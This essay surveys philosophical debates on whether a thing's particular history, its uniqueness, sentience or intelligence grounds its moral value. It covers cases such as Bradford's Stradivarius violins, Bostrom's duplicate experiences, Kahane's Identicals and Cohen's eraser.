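# What grounds moral value: a particular history or experience, sentience, or intelligence?

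## What could make something matter morally?

In moral philosophy, the ground of a thing's value is the feature that gives it that value. Some philosophers hold that an object or an experience can matter because it is that particular one, with a history that nothing else has. Others hold that only the capacity to feel makes anything matter morally, and still others ground moral value in intelligence or the capacity to pursue goals. The answer affects how people should treat animals, landscapes, works of art and one another. Much of the disagreement arises because words like "value" and "unique" have several meanings.

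### Valuable for its own sake

Money matters because of what it buys. Philosophers call this instrumental value, the value a thing has as a means to something else. Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, and the usual way to find it is to keep asking why something is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping people, which is good because it meets their needs. Meeting their needs is good because it pleases them. Someone asked what is good about people being pleased would probably say that it just is.

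The source of a thing's value is a separate question. A ball is round whatever else exists, so roundness is an intrinsic property. A thing has extrinsic properties because of its relations or history, such as a ball being loved by somebody or a canvas having been painted by Monet. Philosophers traditionally assumed that anything valuable for its own sake must get that value from its intrinsic properties.

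In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore (1922) called a kind of value intrinsic when whether a thing has it, and how much, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". The same thing therefore cannot have the value in one setting and lack it in another, and anything exactly like it must have the same value to the same degree. Moore contrasted this with a theory on which "better" means "fitter to survive". Fitness is objective, but a change of circumstances could make the better type the worse one while both stayed exactly as they were, so on that theory goodness would not be intrinsic.

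On Moore's view, a thing cannot have more intrinsic value than an exact duplicate just because it is this particular thing. Two patches of colour can match perfectly and still be two. Each has a property the other lacks, that of being that particular patch. Moore did not count this as a difference in intrinsic nature, so it cannot support a difference in intrinsic value. He meant this to hold even if every valuable thing happens to be one of a kind. If such a thing had a duplicate, the duplicate would have the same intrinsic value, even in a universe with different laws of nature. For Moore, then, a thing gets no intrinsic value from being unique.

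Christine Korsgaard's 1983 paper *Two distinctions in goodness* separates two contrasts that philosophers had traditionally treated as one: final versus instrumental value, and intrinsic versus extrinsic value. Separating them allows that something could be valuable for its own sake because of an extrinsic property. Her examples are mink coats, handsome china and enamelled frying pans, which people choose partly for their own sakes, but only if they have a use for them. Other philosophers have cited rare stamps and the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation.

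Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, defend the possibility with the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. One objection is that the dress is only a means for admirers to feel connected to her. They reply that the wish for a connection may explain why people came to prize the dress without being their reason for prizing it. A wilderness untouched by humans can likewise keep its value for people who could never visit it.

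A subtler objection is that the value belongs to the fact that Diana's dress exists, rather than to the dress itself. Diana is part of that fact, so the fact's value could be intrinsic, and Moore's view would survive. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this gets the explanation backwards: if the existence of the wilderness is good, that is because the wilderness itself is good. They even doubt that the world is better for containing the dress, but think the dress can still be valuable. A sceptic could instead take that doubt as a reason to think the dress has no final value, even though people treasure it.

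### Things with value and beings with moral status

A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. A painting can have final value, meaning value for its own sake, without having moral status. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, compares a painting with a person. There may be a duty not to damage either, but attacking the person wrongs that person, while slashing the painting wrongs perhaps its owner or the public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, utilitarians can express a being's moral status by saying that its welfare has to be included in the sum of welfare. Most of their opponents add that people owe it to the being to treat it properly.

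*Moral Status* gives a narrower analysis, in which a being has moral status only if it has interests and other people's obligations are based on those interests. Paintings and cars have no interests, so nobody can wrong them. This analysis is plausible, but it is already a theory of what grounds moral status, not a neutral definition, because it seems to exclude mountains and perhaps ecosystems, whose status is disputed.

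Moral status seems to be different from a very large amount of final value. Kant said that rational beings have a worth "above all price," which makes better sense as a claim about how to treat them than as a claim that they have infinite value. If their value were infinite, our world would already be the best possible one just for having people in it, and Kant rejected that conclusion.

Not every strong moral reason comes from moral status. A parent has at least two reasons not to kill her child: the child's moral status, which gives everyone the same reason, and her relationship with the child, which gives a reason only to her. Killing her own child might be worse than killing a stranger's, even though the two children have the same moral status.

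### What "because" can mean

When someone says that a thing matters because of some feature, that feature may be the ground of its value, meaning what makes it valuable. A standard example is the pleasantness of an experience, which makes the experience good.

The feature may instead be an enhancer, which adds value only to something that is already valuable. Rarity is the usual candidate. In *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, Bradford imagines a find of thousands of ancient Roman coins, each valuable as a relic of a lost civilisation. On the view she is examining, a coin that was also rare would be worth more, but its rarity would only add to the value it already had as a relic.

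Enabling conditions must hold for the ground to give something value. People may prize a mink coat for its sheen and cut, but on Korsgaard's account they would not prize it for its own sake if coats had no use. It is debatable whether usefulness only enables the coat's value or is also part of the ground, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen describe the case both ways. They credit Jonathan Dancy with the general distinction between features that generate a value and features that enable them to generate it.

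This distinction matters more for claims about history than for most others. It is a bold claim that a dog matters because of its years with a family. A more modest claim is that those years add something to a dog that already mattered, in which case some other feature must ground its moral value.

### Five senses of "this one"

Particularity is whatever sets an item apart from all others, and at least five things can do that. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* helps distinguish them. A forger copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* so exactly that every molecule of pigment matches.

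The original and the copy are still two numerically distinct paintings, so each has bare identity, the sense in which each of Moore's two patches is itself. Before the forger made the copy, the original was also qualitatively unique, because no other painting had the same look and materials. The copy ended that uniqueness without changing the original.

She has not changed its history either. El Greco painted only one of the two. Since he is dead, nothing new can have the property of being his work, so that property is unrepeatable (Bradford's word is "unreinstantiable"). Bradford argues that such properties can give a thing irreplaceable value. If that value is lost, no new thing can make up for it in the same way, even if the total amount of value is restored.

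A fourth kind of particularity comes from a relation to someone. If a couple got engaged in front of the original, it is special to them and perhaps to nobody else. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) treats mementos as things people value for their own sake because of such a link. Langton, in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, describes a man who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage. On her account, he values it neither as a tool nor for its own sake, so his attitude doesn't fit the old distinction between means and ends. If she is right, some attachments to particular things are not evidence that those things have final value.

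The last possibility is the specific content of an experience, such as exactly how that stormy sky looks to someone standing in front of it. A visitor looking at the forgery could have an experience with the same content, though people often call experiences unrepeatable. The event of this person having the experience on this afternoon cannot happen twice, but that event belongs with identity and history.

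### Feeling, intelligence and agency

The other proposed grounds, sentience and intelligence, are capacities that many beings can share. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) begins with the best-known statement of the contrast between them, Jeremy Bentham's 1789 remark that what counts is whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk.

A creature has phenomenal consciousness if there is something it is like to be that creature. Seeing blue feels like something to a conscious creature, for example, while a camera that records blue presumably feels nothing. Sentience here has a narrower meaning, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A being that experienced colours without any pleasure, pain or mood would be conscious but not sentient. Intelligence is the capacity to learn, reason and solve problems. Agency is the capacity to have goals and act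 on them, whether or not the agent feels anything.

Something can have one of these capacities but little or none of another. A newborn baby feels pain but can reason very little. A program that finds tumours in X-rays solves a hard problem but does not act on goals, while an insect heading for food has a goal but little intelligence. People disagree about how widely these capacities extend, and Owe and colleagues cite research that considers sentience and intelligence in plants and even single-celled organisms.

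Being able to act morally is different from mattering morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* points out that the beings who can recognise moral claims are not the same class as the beings who can suffer wrongs. A dog has no duties to anybody, but someone who kicks it for fun plausibly wrongs it.

### Alike in every respect, alike in value

Suppose a bank manager wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It is hard to make sense of the idea that a second act could match the first in every detail (the sum, the method, the client's trust, all the consequences) and yet be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* uses this case to introduce the principle that ethical facts supervene on other facts, which means that if two possible things are alike in all the underlying respects, they are alike in all ethical respects. The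 principle also applies to people. According to *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism*, two people who were alike in every other way could not differ morally.

Universalizability is the counterpart for judgements, and it requires anyone who judges one case in a certain way to judge every relevantly similar case the same way. The philosopher R. M. Hare imagined someone who calls one act right and another wrong while insisting that the two acts are alike in every other respect. Listeners would be puzzled, and if the speaker persisted, they would start to suspect that he did not understand the words.

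Neither principle identifies what grounds value. Supervenience means only that value does not vary unless something else does, so the ground could be history, feeling or intelligence. It is also weaker than Moore's view, on which only intrinsic properties count. Supervenience allows relations and histories to count too, so El Greco's canvas may be worth more than the forger's.

"Because it is this one" fits much less well. A twin universe could contain a canvas just like one of El Greco's, painted by someone just like him and with a matching past. Someone who says that our canvas matters more only because it is this one hasn't identified any difference in what the two are like. She could insist that bare identity is one of the underlying facts, but any two things differ in identity, so the principle would then rule out nothing. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reject Moore's view that final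 value depends only on intrinsic properties, but they agree with him that intrinsic value depends only on qualitative properties. They think this is certainly true and follows from universalizability.

History has a little of the same difficulty, because "it belonged to Diana" also names an individual. Someone who thinks the dress matters because it was Diana's has to say what it is about Diana that matters, and then accept that the dress of an exactly similar princess would matter as much. The difficulty is smaller for relations to a valuer. "She is my daughter" picks out one child, but every parent can give the same reason for valuing their own.

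*Moral supervenience* (2018) challenges supervenience by arguing that a world could match ours in all natural respects and yet have different moral principles. It could then be permissible for a trolley driver to kill one person to save five in our world but wrong in the other. Even if this is right, the argument compares worlds with different moral principles, so it doesn't support ranking one of two exactly similar things above the other under the same principles.

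### Five test cases

Each column of the table covers one candidate ground, on the assumption that it is enough by itself to make something matter. "Matters" means having final value in the history column and having moral status in the others.

| Case | A particular history | Capacity to feel | Intelligence | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worn penny | Matters: no other coin has had its owners and knocks | Does not matter | Does not matter | Does not matter |
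| A river's course | Matters: one sequence of floods and rockfalls cut it | Does not matter | Does not matter | Does not matter |
| A dog | Matters | Matters | Matters, perhaps less than a person | Matters |
| A person | Matters | Matters | Matters | Matters |
| A chess program | Each copy matters for its own run of games, though all share the same code | Does not matter, if it feels nothing | Matters, if skill at one game is enough | Matters, if choosing moves in order to win is having a goal |

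Everything has a unique history, so one objection to grounding moral value in history is that it would exclude nothing. Feeling is also distinct from intelligence and agency, since a chess program could count as an intelligent agent without feeling anything, while a newborn baby clearly feels but may not count as intelligent. Most people believe that babies have the highest moral status and that most animals do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of the grounds of moral status suggests that no existing theory fully accounts for both beliefs.

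## Does something matter less if there are others exactly like it?

Moore held that an exact duplicate of a valuable thing must have the same intrinsic value as the original. Stamp collectors seem to disagree. In 1918 the United States issued a 24-cent stamp with a picture of an aeroplane, and on one sheet of a hundred the aeroplane was printed upside down. Collectors prize these stamps, known as Inverted Jennies, far above the correctly printed ones. They would hardly do so if the whole run had the same error.

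### The uniqueness thesis

In 1965 the philosopher Monroe Beardsley described a misprinted stamp of this sort as valuable for its own sake, because it isn't valuable for the sake of anything else. Yet its value depends entirely on what other stamps are like. Shelly Kagan argued in 1998 that if uniqueness can affect how valuable something is for its own sake, then such value does not depend only on intrinsic properties, because uniqueness is a relation between a thing and whatever else exists. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen made the same point about rare things that are neither a means to anything valuable nor part of a larger valuable whole. These philosophers share the claim that being unique gives a thing value for its own sake, which Bradford calls the uniqueness thesis.

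The thesis that uniqueness alone makes a thing valuable is too strong. Suppose a machine at a toothbrush factory malfunctions and one toothbrush comes out curled like a corkscrew. It is unique, but it is still just a bad toothbrush. Because of cases like this, Beardsley and Kagan both hold that uniqueness can only enhance value that a thing has on other grounds.

This retreat makes the stamp hard to explain. A stamp seems to be like money, worth having only for what it can get, so if a misprint gives it final value, uniqueness has created final value where there was none. Bradford replies on behalf of the thesis that old stamps, like her Roman coins, are relics of a past era and would have some final value even if they were common. That reply works for a stamp from 1918 but less well for one misprinted last week, which collectors might want just as much. A defender of the thesis would probably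 have to say that the new stamp has a high price but no final value.

Snowflakes are a different sort of counterexample. People say that no two are alike, but it is hard to believe that each one is valuable for its own sake. Bradford thinks this is because every snowflake differs from every other, so there is no standard snowflake to stand out from. That is also why it makes no sense to call a snowflake rare. A few inverted stamps, by contrast, stand out against many correct ones that all look the same. She therefore counts an object as qualitatively unique only if it differs in some respect from the other members of its class and those other members resemble one another.

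The condition excludes snowflakes, but it also excludes people. People all differ from one another too, and there is no standard person for one of them to stand out from, as an inverted stamp stands out from normal ones. Anyone who thinks that people matter because each is unique needs a different account of uniqueness from the one that fits stamps.

### What to do with 650 violins

Bradford thinks the uniqueness thesis is false even for stamps and violins. She starts from the principle, which many philosophers accept, that if something is good for its own sake, there is some reason to bring about more of it, though other reasons may outweigh that one. If uniqueness makes valuable things better, there should be some reason to bring about more uniqueness. She then considers the ways to do this.

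Printing more Inverted Jenny stamps in order to have more rare things would be self-defeating, because each new stamp would make the others less rare. Making new things unlike anything else would avoid this problem, but hardly anybody thinks there is a reason to make an original object however bad it is. People do encourage artists to make original work, but originality is a by-product of the creative work they value. Someone who buys a house in a street of identical houses may paint the front door a different colour to make the place feel like her own, and not just any oddity would do that. If uniqueness gave everyone in the street a reason to make their house different, and they all did so, none of the houses would stand out.

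The remaining option is to make something unusual even more unusual. The owner of a Stradivarius violin could paint it with green and white stripes or add a string, but destroying other violins would be more effective. About 650 Stradivarius instruments survive, and destroying 649 of them would make the last one much more distinctive. The loss would outweigh the gain, but the uniqueness thesis implies that there would be a gain, and so some reason to do it. The thesis also implies that there would be some reason to kill all but one of the giant pandas, or to wipe out life on another planet if astronomers found it, so that Earth would be the only planet with life. Bradford thinks there is no reason at all to do any of these things.

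The natural reply is that uniqueness adds only a tiny amount of value. The reason to destroy the violins would then be too weak to notice, so people's feeling that there is no such reason would prove little. Bradford grants this for the moment and asks what would happen if only one Stradivarius were left. Musicians now play these instruments and take them on planes and in taxis. People would protect the last one far more carefully, and some would give large sums for its safekeeping. She says she would take a bullet for it, but is less sure she would do so for one of several. If the strength of a reason depends on the amount of value at stake, a tiny increase in value can't explain why the reason to protect the violin becomes so much stronger. A large increase could explain it, but would also bring back a strong reason to destroy the other 649.

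Bradford considers several ways to avoid the conclusion that we have a reason to destroy violins. One is that promoting value may sometimes mean preserving good things rather than making more of them. But it is usually good to make more of what is good, so the exception needs an explanation. The explanation can't be that nobody can increase uniqueness, because destroying violins would increase it.

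Another suggestion is that the principle about promoting value applies only to moral value, whereas the value of violins and temples is aesthetic or historical. Bradford replies that an original Shakespeare folio matters for more than its beauty, which belongs to the plays rather than the copy, and that it seems good simply that such things exist. In her view, anyone who insists that uniqueness only ever adds aesthetic value has given up the uniqueness thesis.

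A more radical reply is to reject the principle and hold that different values call for different responses, such as respect or admiration. Bradford doesn't think this is wrong, but it doesn't explain why people should preserve unique things yet have no reason to create more of them, or why the reasons to preserve a rare thing become so much stronger when it becomes the only one. Her own explanation is that the last violin has irreplaceable value, which comes from its history rather than from its being unlike other violins.

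A defender could also say that the last violin does not become more valuable, but that losing it would be worse than losing one of many. *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) traces a related idea to Thomas Aquinas, who said that even if an angel is better than a stone, two angels may not be better than one angel and one stone. In such theories, each additional member of a kind usually adds less value than the one before.

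Suppose the first Stradivarius is worth 100, the second adds 50, the third adds 33, and the *n*th adds 100/*n*. All 650 together are then worth about 705. Losing one would lower the total by about 0.15, while losing the last one left would lower it by 100. Destroying 649 would reduce the total from 705 to 100, so there would be no reason to do it. The exact figures don't matter. A loss of 0.15 is implausibly low for a Stradivarius, but it would be higher if the value added by each violin fell more slowly.

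This avoids Bradford's dilemma, but it raises another problem. If what counts is having something of that kind, then a perfect new copy of the last Stradivarius would count as another one, and the original would need much less protection. Many people would still guard the original just as carefully. If they are right, the violin's history must have been what mattered to them, and its being one of a kind was at most a sign of what they could lose.

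### The last rhino

The same doubt arises about rare animals. James (2024), in *Rarity and Endangerment*, imagines a woman called Maria who admires a rhino named Tukul at the zoo. When the keeper tells her that Tukul is a Javan rhino, one of the last of his kind, she starts to think of him as precious. The environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott once claimed that an individual deer is precious in inverse proportion to the number of deer. But a very harmful organism would not seem to gain value by becoming rarer, so at most rarity amplifies value that is already there. James is not sure that rarity amplifies an animal's final value at all. He finds it plausible that learning Tukul is a Javan rhino merely draws Maria's attention to value he had all along.

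Rarity can still make an animal more valuable for the sake of other things. Seeing a rare animal gives visitors a bittersweet pleasure. More importantly, Tukul could breed and help save his species, and each fertile rhino matters more for that purpose when there are fewer of them. But this kind of value depends on the danger of extinction and follows rarity only roughly. Suppose Tukul and two females are the last three fertile Javan rhinos, and both females die without young. Tukul is now as rare as an animal can be, but he has lost his value for breeding because he has no one to breed with. He has a new importance, since the species will end when he dies, but that is still value for the sake of the species.

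James also suggests, more speculatively, that the death of the last of a kind is a greater loss because a way of experiencing the world disappears too. When a man dies, his mother's ring and the scratch that reminded him of moving house lose the meaning they had for him. Some of those meanings survive if his wife does, but far fewer survive if he was the last of his people, because nobody else speaks his language or knows what a certain tilt of the head means. Similarly, other Javan rhinos probably experience the world much as Tukul does, so his death would be a greater loss if he were the last. James counts this too as value for the sake of something else, because Tukul's survival prevents a loss.

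According to this suggestion, similar lives partly make up for what is lost when an individual dies. An exact duplicate should then fully make up for that loss, at least where ways of experiencing the world are concerned.

### Two copies of the same pain

In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Nick Bostrom asks whether a duplicate experience counts at all. If two brains are in exactly the same state, are there two experiences or only one? If a computer could run a conscious mind, would running the same program twice with the same inputs produce twice as much experience?

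Suppose the mind is in pain that rates 10 on some scale of badness. If the second run produces a second experience, a view Bostrom calls duplication, the total is 20, though nobody feels a pain of more than 10. If the two runs produce a single experience, the total is 10, and switching off one of the machines would not reduce the pain.

Bostrom argues that two exactly identical experiences are still two separate experiences. One of his arguments starts from the possibility that the universe is so large, or infinite, that every possible human experience occurs somewhere in it, if only by chance. If exact duplicates made up only one experience, torturing someone would not add any pain to such a universe, and giving a patient an anaesthetic would not remove any, because the same pain would exist elsewhere anyway. Nothing anyone did would change which experiences exist. That is very hard to accept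 for anyone who thinks that actions matter because of what they make people feel.

A critic might object to inferring how many experiences there are from a claim about ethics. She could agree that there are two pains but deny that the second makes things worse. But the large universe is just as much of a problem for her. If every pain already has a duplicate somewhere, and duplicates do not make things worse, then no new pain makes things worse.

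Counting every copy also raises difficulties if the universe is infinite. An infinite universe could already contain infinite pain, and adding more would leave the total infinite. In a finite universe, however large, the sum works normally. We could also avoid totals and say that torture is wrong because of what it does to its victim. That seems right, but it doesn't support the view that duplicates count for less, because the victim suffers no less when someone in another galaxy is suffering in the same way.

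Bostrom makes the stranger suggestion that, in cases between one brain and two fully separate ones, there could be a fractional number of exactly similar experiences. If one experience contains 10 units of pain, one and a half would contain 15. The fraction changes how much of the experience there is, but a pain is no less bad because others are exactly like it.

### A million duplicate lives

A life contains much more than pains and pleasures, so its uniqueness might matter more than theirs. McGinn argues in *The Value of a Life* that it does. He imagines a woman with a million exact duplicates across the universe, each of whom thinks, feels and achieves just what she does. If she dies, they will go on living lives exactly like hers. Any of them could take her place and finish her work, and if someone arranged the switch carefully, even her husband would not notice. McGinn concludes that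 her life is less valuable than it would be if she were the only one. He thinks it should be less valuable even to her, because she would have to admit that others could contribute everything she does.

McGinn supports this with an example about birds. Two species descend from a remote common ancestor and evolve by different routes for millions of years, until nobody can tell them apart. If one of them dies out, he says, that is surely less bad than the extinction of a species unlike any other. He thinks it is also less of a tragedy when someone with duplicates dies.

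The comparison is weaker than it looks. When one of the two species goes extinct, birds with those features still exist, so the loss to nature may well be smaller. But the last bird of the dying species loses no less, and people with duplicates are in the same position as that bird. A hospital can more easily do without a surgeon if it has many others who are equally good, but her friendships and plans are worth no less to her, and she would lose just as much by dying.

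McGinn could accept some of this. He claims only that uniqueness is part of what makes a life valuable, and he allows that each duplicate may still have value as an individual, though less than if she were the only one.

Bostrom's large universe is a problem for this more modest claim too. If the universe is big enough, everybody has exact duplicates, so cosmologists could show that every human life is worth less, and every death is less of a tragedy, than people had thought. It is hard to believe that any discovery about distant galaxies could show that. McGinn might say that only duplicates close enough to take someone's place are relevant, but his own example puts them all over the universe. If distance mattered, he would be concerned more with whether people can be replaced than with whether they are unique.

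### What is missing from the lives of the Identicals

In *Individuality as Difference*, Kahane (2024) gives a more careful defence of the idea that being different from others matters. He imagines a world of people called the Identicals, who look the same, have the same personalities, hobbies and pasts, and think the same thing at any given moment. Most readers will find this disturbing, but the usual explanations do not apply. No dictator has forced the Identicals to conform, and no scientist has cloned them from an original. They choose freely and are true to themselves, but they always happen to choose the same things.

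According to Kahane, the Identicals lack individuality, and this is a loss for each of them. He thinks this shows a gap in current theories of well-being. The Identicals could be perfectly content, so nothing would be wrong with their lives if only pleasure were good for people. All their desires could come true. They could also have the knowledge, achievements and appreciation of beauty that are goods on other theories. Kahane concludes that being different from other people is good for a person in itself.

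He also denies that individuality grounds moral status. The Identicals are separate people who can reason and run their own lives, so they have the same rights as anybody else. If it is wrong to throw one person in front of a runaway trolley to save five, it is just as wrong to do that to an Identical. Robert Nozick had briefly suggested that moral importance might require a unique point of view, but he dropped the uniqueness requirement after considering that a self could have an exact duplicate.

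Similarly, Kagan suggests that humans have a higher status than animals partly because humans set their own ends, which differ at least somewhat from those of other people. Kahane replies that most animals are more individual than the Identicals. If individuality raised a being's status, the Identicals' status would be no higher than that of animals, even though they can reason as well as any human. He finds that very hard to believe. Kagan could point out that the Identicals set their own ends, but then their status would come from their autonomy rather than their individuality.

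Individuality in this sense differs from both rarity and diversity. The last human on Earth would be extremely rare but would have nobody to be different from. Diversity belongs to a group. If one Identical among thousands became markedly different from the rest, the world would be only slightly more diverse, but Kahane thinks the change would be momentous for that person.

Some differences would not help the Identicals, such as having unique fingerprints or different numbers of hairs. Kahane agrees with Kagan that being different can't create value out of nothing, so the toothbrush is not a counterexample to his view. A difference benefits someone only if it relates to something already worthwhile. Overcoming unusual difficulties to climb a mountain can count, but wearing unusual socks on the way up doesn't. Kahane also denies that a serial killer benefits from having an original method.

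Kahane also sketches a way of measuring individuality, which is to compare a person with every other person, count only the differences that relate to value, and add up the results. He thinks the first differences matter most, because they make someone a distinct individual, and that further differences add less and less. On the simplest version, one exact double would hardly lower a person's score, since she would still differ from everyone else. Kahane suspects that discovering a double should matter more than that, so he also considers a version in which extreme similarity is positively bad.

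Much depends on how far we should trust the feeling that something is wrong in the world of the Identicals. A hedonist can say that the Identicals are happy and don't mind being alike, so nothing is wrong, and that the feeling comes from imagining grey crowds and secret police. Kahane answers that an Identical would have perfectly good reason to try to be different, even if it meant giving something up. But people can sensibly want things that would not make their lives better. Kahane accepts that he can't explain the value of individuality without relying on intuitions that his readers already share to some extent.

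Kahane has evidence that these intuitions are not just a modern fashion. In an Egyptian text from around 4,000 years ago, a writer complains that everything has already been said and wishes for words that the ancestors never used. Kahane's view implies that many people in traditional villages, who repeated their parents' lives, were missing something important. He accepts this and compares it with the widely held belief that many people in the past had too little autonomy. Someone who finds this implication patronising has a reason to doubt the view, though not a decisive one.

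### Variety as a good of the whole

Kahane thinks individuality is good for the person who has it. In *Valuing Diversity*, Livermore (2024) claims that a world with more varied experiences is better, other things being equal, even if nobody in it is better off.

Livermore's main example is a plan to colonise space. A civilisation sends out ships carrying frozen embryos, and each ship becomes a permanent home for about a million people. Filling every ship with genetically identical embryos is much cheaper, so it would produce more colonies and more people with good lives, but the colonies would remain extremely similar over time. The alternative is fewer colonies, each with a different population. To rule out the obvious practical reasons for preferring the varied colonies, Livermore assumes that total well-being is higher on the identical plan, even after allowing for the risk that one disaster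 might destroy many similar colonies, and that the colonists do not care that they have near-copies elsewhere. He still thinks there is some reason to prefer the varied colonies.

Livermore compares this with equality. Many people think that a fairer distribution of well-being among persons is better even if the total stays the same. He thinks a more varied distribution of well-being among experiences can be better too. But only beings with experiences matter on this view, so an empty but beautiful planet, which Moore thought better than an ugly one, has no value.

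Livermore thinks a measure of diversity devised by the economist Martin Weitzman could make the idea more precise. It starts with one member of a group, adds the member nearest to it, then the member nearest to either of those, and so on, adding up the distances. An exact duplicate adds nothing because its distance from the original is zero. Nobody knows how to measure the distance between two experiences exactly, but some comparisons are easy. The experiences of two American undergraduates are closer to each other than to those of a Sumerian farmer in 2500 BCE.

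A measure of diversity can give different results for experiences and for whole lives. Suppose Abe, Betty and Caleb each have experiences X, Y and Z, in that order. In another world, Abe has X, Y and Z, Betty has X, Y and Y, and Caleb has X, Z and Z. Each experience occurs three times in both worlds, so their experiences are equally diverse, but the three lives are identical in the first world and all different in the second. Livermore prefers to compare lives, because it may be impossible to divide a life into separate experiences.

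Livermore does not extend the idea to suffering. If rare suffering made the world better by making it more diverse, there could be a reason to prefer a world in which someone suffers in an unusual way to one in which she has a good but common life. He therefore thinks that suffering counts the same however common it is, which fits Bostrom's total of 20 for two identical pains. But two identical pleasures could be worth less together than two different ones. Travis Timmerman and Felipe Pereira have called a similar asymmetry ad hoc in Ben Bramble's theory, on which exactly repeated pleasures add nothing to a person's life. Livermore replies that well-being and suffering are very different, and that there was never any reason to expect them to work the same way.

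A more serious problem is how to treat people who are already alive. Suppose there is enough medicine to save either a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform one. Livermore admits that the value of diversity gives a reason to save the first group, and that this may conflict with treating everyone with equal respect. He suggests that equal respect could take priority here, while diversity might count for more in deciding who receives fertility treatment, since that affects who will come into existence. If variety grounded moral status, people from the large culture would have a weaker claim to the medicine. On Livermore's view, both groups have the same moral status, and variety is a separate reason to prefer one outcome.

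Other definitions of diversity have worse results. The first one Baum and Owe consider depends partly on balance, meaning how evenly a group divides among its categories. By that standard, killing members of the larger culture could make the population more diverse, which is the same problem as in Bradford's violin example. They also discuss a milder example from Mathieu Bouville: prisons hold fewer women than men, so improving the balance would mean imprisoning more women. Baum and Owe take this as a sign that other values sometimes outweigh diversity. They conclude that many kinds of diversity have some intrinsic value, but that it may be weak compared with other intrinsic values. Under the Weitzman measure, at least, removing an exact duplicate doesn't increase diversity, because the total stays the same.

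If every possible experience already occurs somewhere, as in Bostrom's universe, nobody can make the universe more varied, so this reason to prefer the varied colonies disappears. Livermore could say that only variety within some smaller region counts, but he would need to explain why.

### Digital replicas

Developers can now make a digital duplicate of a person by training software on their messages, recordings and videos. The duplicate responds much as that person would, without the person controlling it. In *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* (2024), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm suggest that such duplicates could make people less scarce and therefore less valuable. A duplicate might copy the set of properties that makes a person unique, and it might help them pursue more goals than they could alone in one lifetime.

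One weakness of this argument is that a thing becomes less scarce only if there are more of it. Another Inverted Jenny stamp would make Inverted Jennies less scarce, but a replica of a teacher is not another copy of her in that sense. If the replica isn't the teacher, she hasn't given the lessons it gives, so she can still do only as much as before. The argument also treats people like rare stamps, but everyone differs from everyone else, so being different does not make anyone stand out.

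A more subtle argument is that replicas leave people as unique as ever but could still take away their special value. On this view, a person's special value comes from what he or she has done with other people. Suppose a daughter sat beside her father in hospital. A replica of her could have a record of that day, or even seem to remember it, but it was not there. However, her having been there gives her special value only because people care about who was there. If replicas come to serve as teachers, therapists and stand-ins for the dead, the difference between the person and the replica could start to seem unimportant. People might then stop valuing one another for their histories, even though those histories would be as unique as before.

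This is not a plausible account of moral status, though it may be a good prediction about what people will come to care about. Cruelty to a hermit is wrong even if everybody has forgotten him and society has lost interest in his past. At most, the argument is about the extra value that people have for those who know them, and even there it assumes that a shared past matters only as long as people think it does. Someone who believes that the hours in the hospital really do give the father a reason to treasure his daughter in particular would say that he would be mistaken if he came to see the replica as just as good.

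## Can a particular history make a thing worth keeping for its own sake?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen kept the same eraser throughout his academic career, and it became rounded and dingy. He said he would hate to lose it, even if he could replace it with one of identical shape and colour. The eraser wasn't rare, and only its past made him want to keep it. "I want my eraser, with its history," he wrote in a 2011 essay. *History, Value, and Irreplaceability* (Matthes, 2013) discusses the essay at length.

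### The eraser and the statue

Cohen's essay defends what he calls conservatism, a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. He argues against the view that things matter only because of the value they contain. On that view, if someone destroys a statue and makes a slightly more beautiful one, the world has gained and nobody has reason to regret the loss.

Cohen described two ways of valuing something that don't fit this picture. In personal valuing, someone values a thing because of its special relation to them, as Cohen valued his eraser. Other people have no reason to keep the eraser, except perhaps consideration for him. In particular valuing, someone values a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, whether or not they have any connection with it. Cohen thought that anyone who happily destroyed a fine statue to make a slightly better one would be treating the first as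 a mere container for its value. There is a reason not to destroy the statue, though other reasons can outweigh it. He allowed that it could be right to replace an old building with the greatest building ever, and still reasonable to be distraught at losing the old one.

Of Cohen's examples, only the eraser's value depends on history. Cohen said there is a reason not to destroy a painting for its pigments even if the artist finished it five minutes ago and would use them to paint a better one. The painting has almost no history, and it deserves protection because it is good and already exists. Particular value therefore belongs only to things that are already valuable, and it can't explain why they are. It would give no reason to keep a worn penny unless the penny had final value on some other ground. Personal value doesn't require the thing to be valuable already, but it gives a reason to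 only one person. Neither idea amounts to the claim that a history can make something valuable for everybody.

### Sandcastles, pleasures and a college

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, states Cohen's principle more precisely: if an existing thing has final value, there is some reason to preserve it, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it. Nebel refers to final value where Cohen referred to intrinsic value, because Princess Diana's dress also seems worth preserving, and its value depends on its relation to her.

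Nebel agrees with Cohen that people should care about valuable things and not just about the amount of value in the world, but he doesn't think the principle follows. Suppose a collector values one of Diana's dresses she owns for its own sake, but loses it in acquiring another of Diana's dresses that is just as valuable in the same way. It isn't obvious that she has anything more to regret than someone who finds a ten-dollar note just as one of his own blows away. Samuel Scheffler makes a similar point with the case of a painter called Jill, which Quigley (2024) describes in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*. Jill cares about making particular paintings, not about increasing the total amount of art, but she has no special interest in preserving existing paintings.

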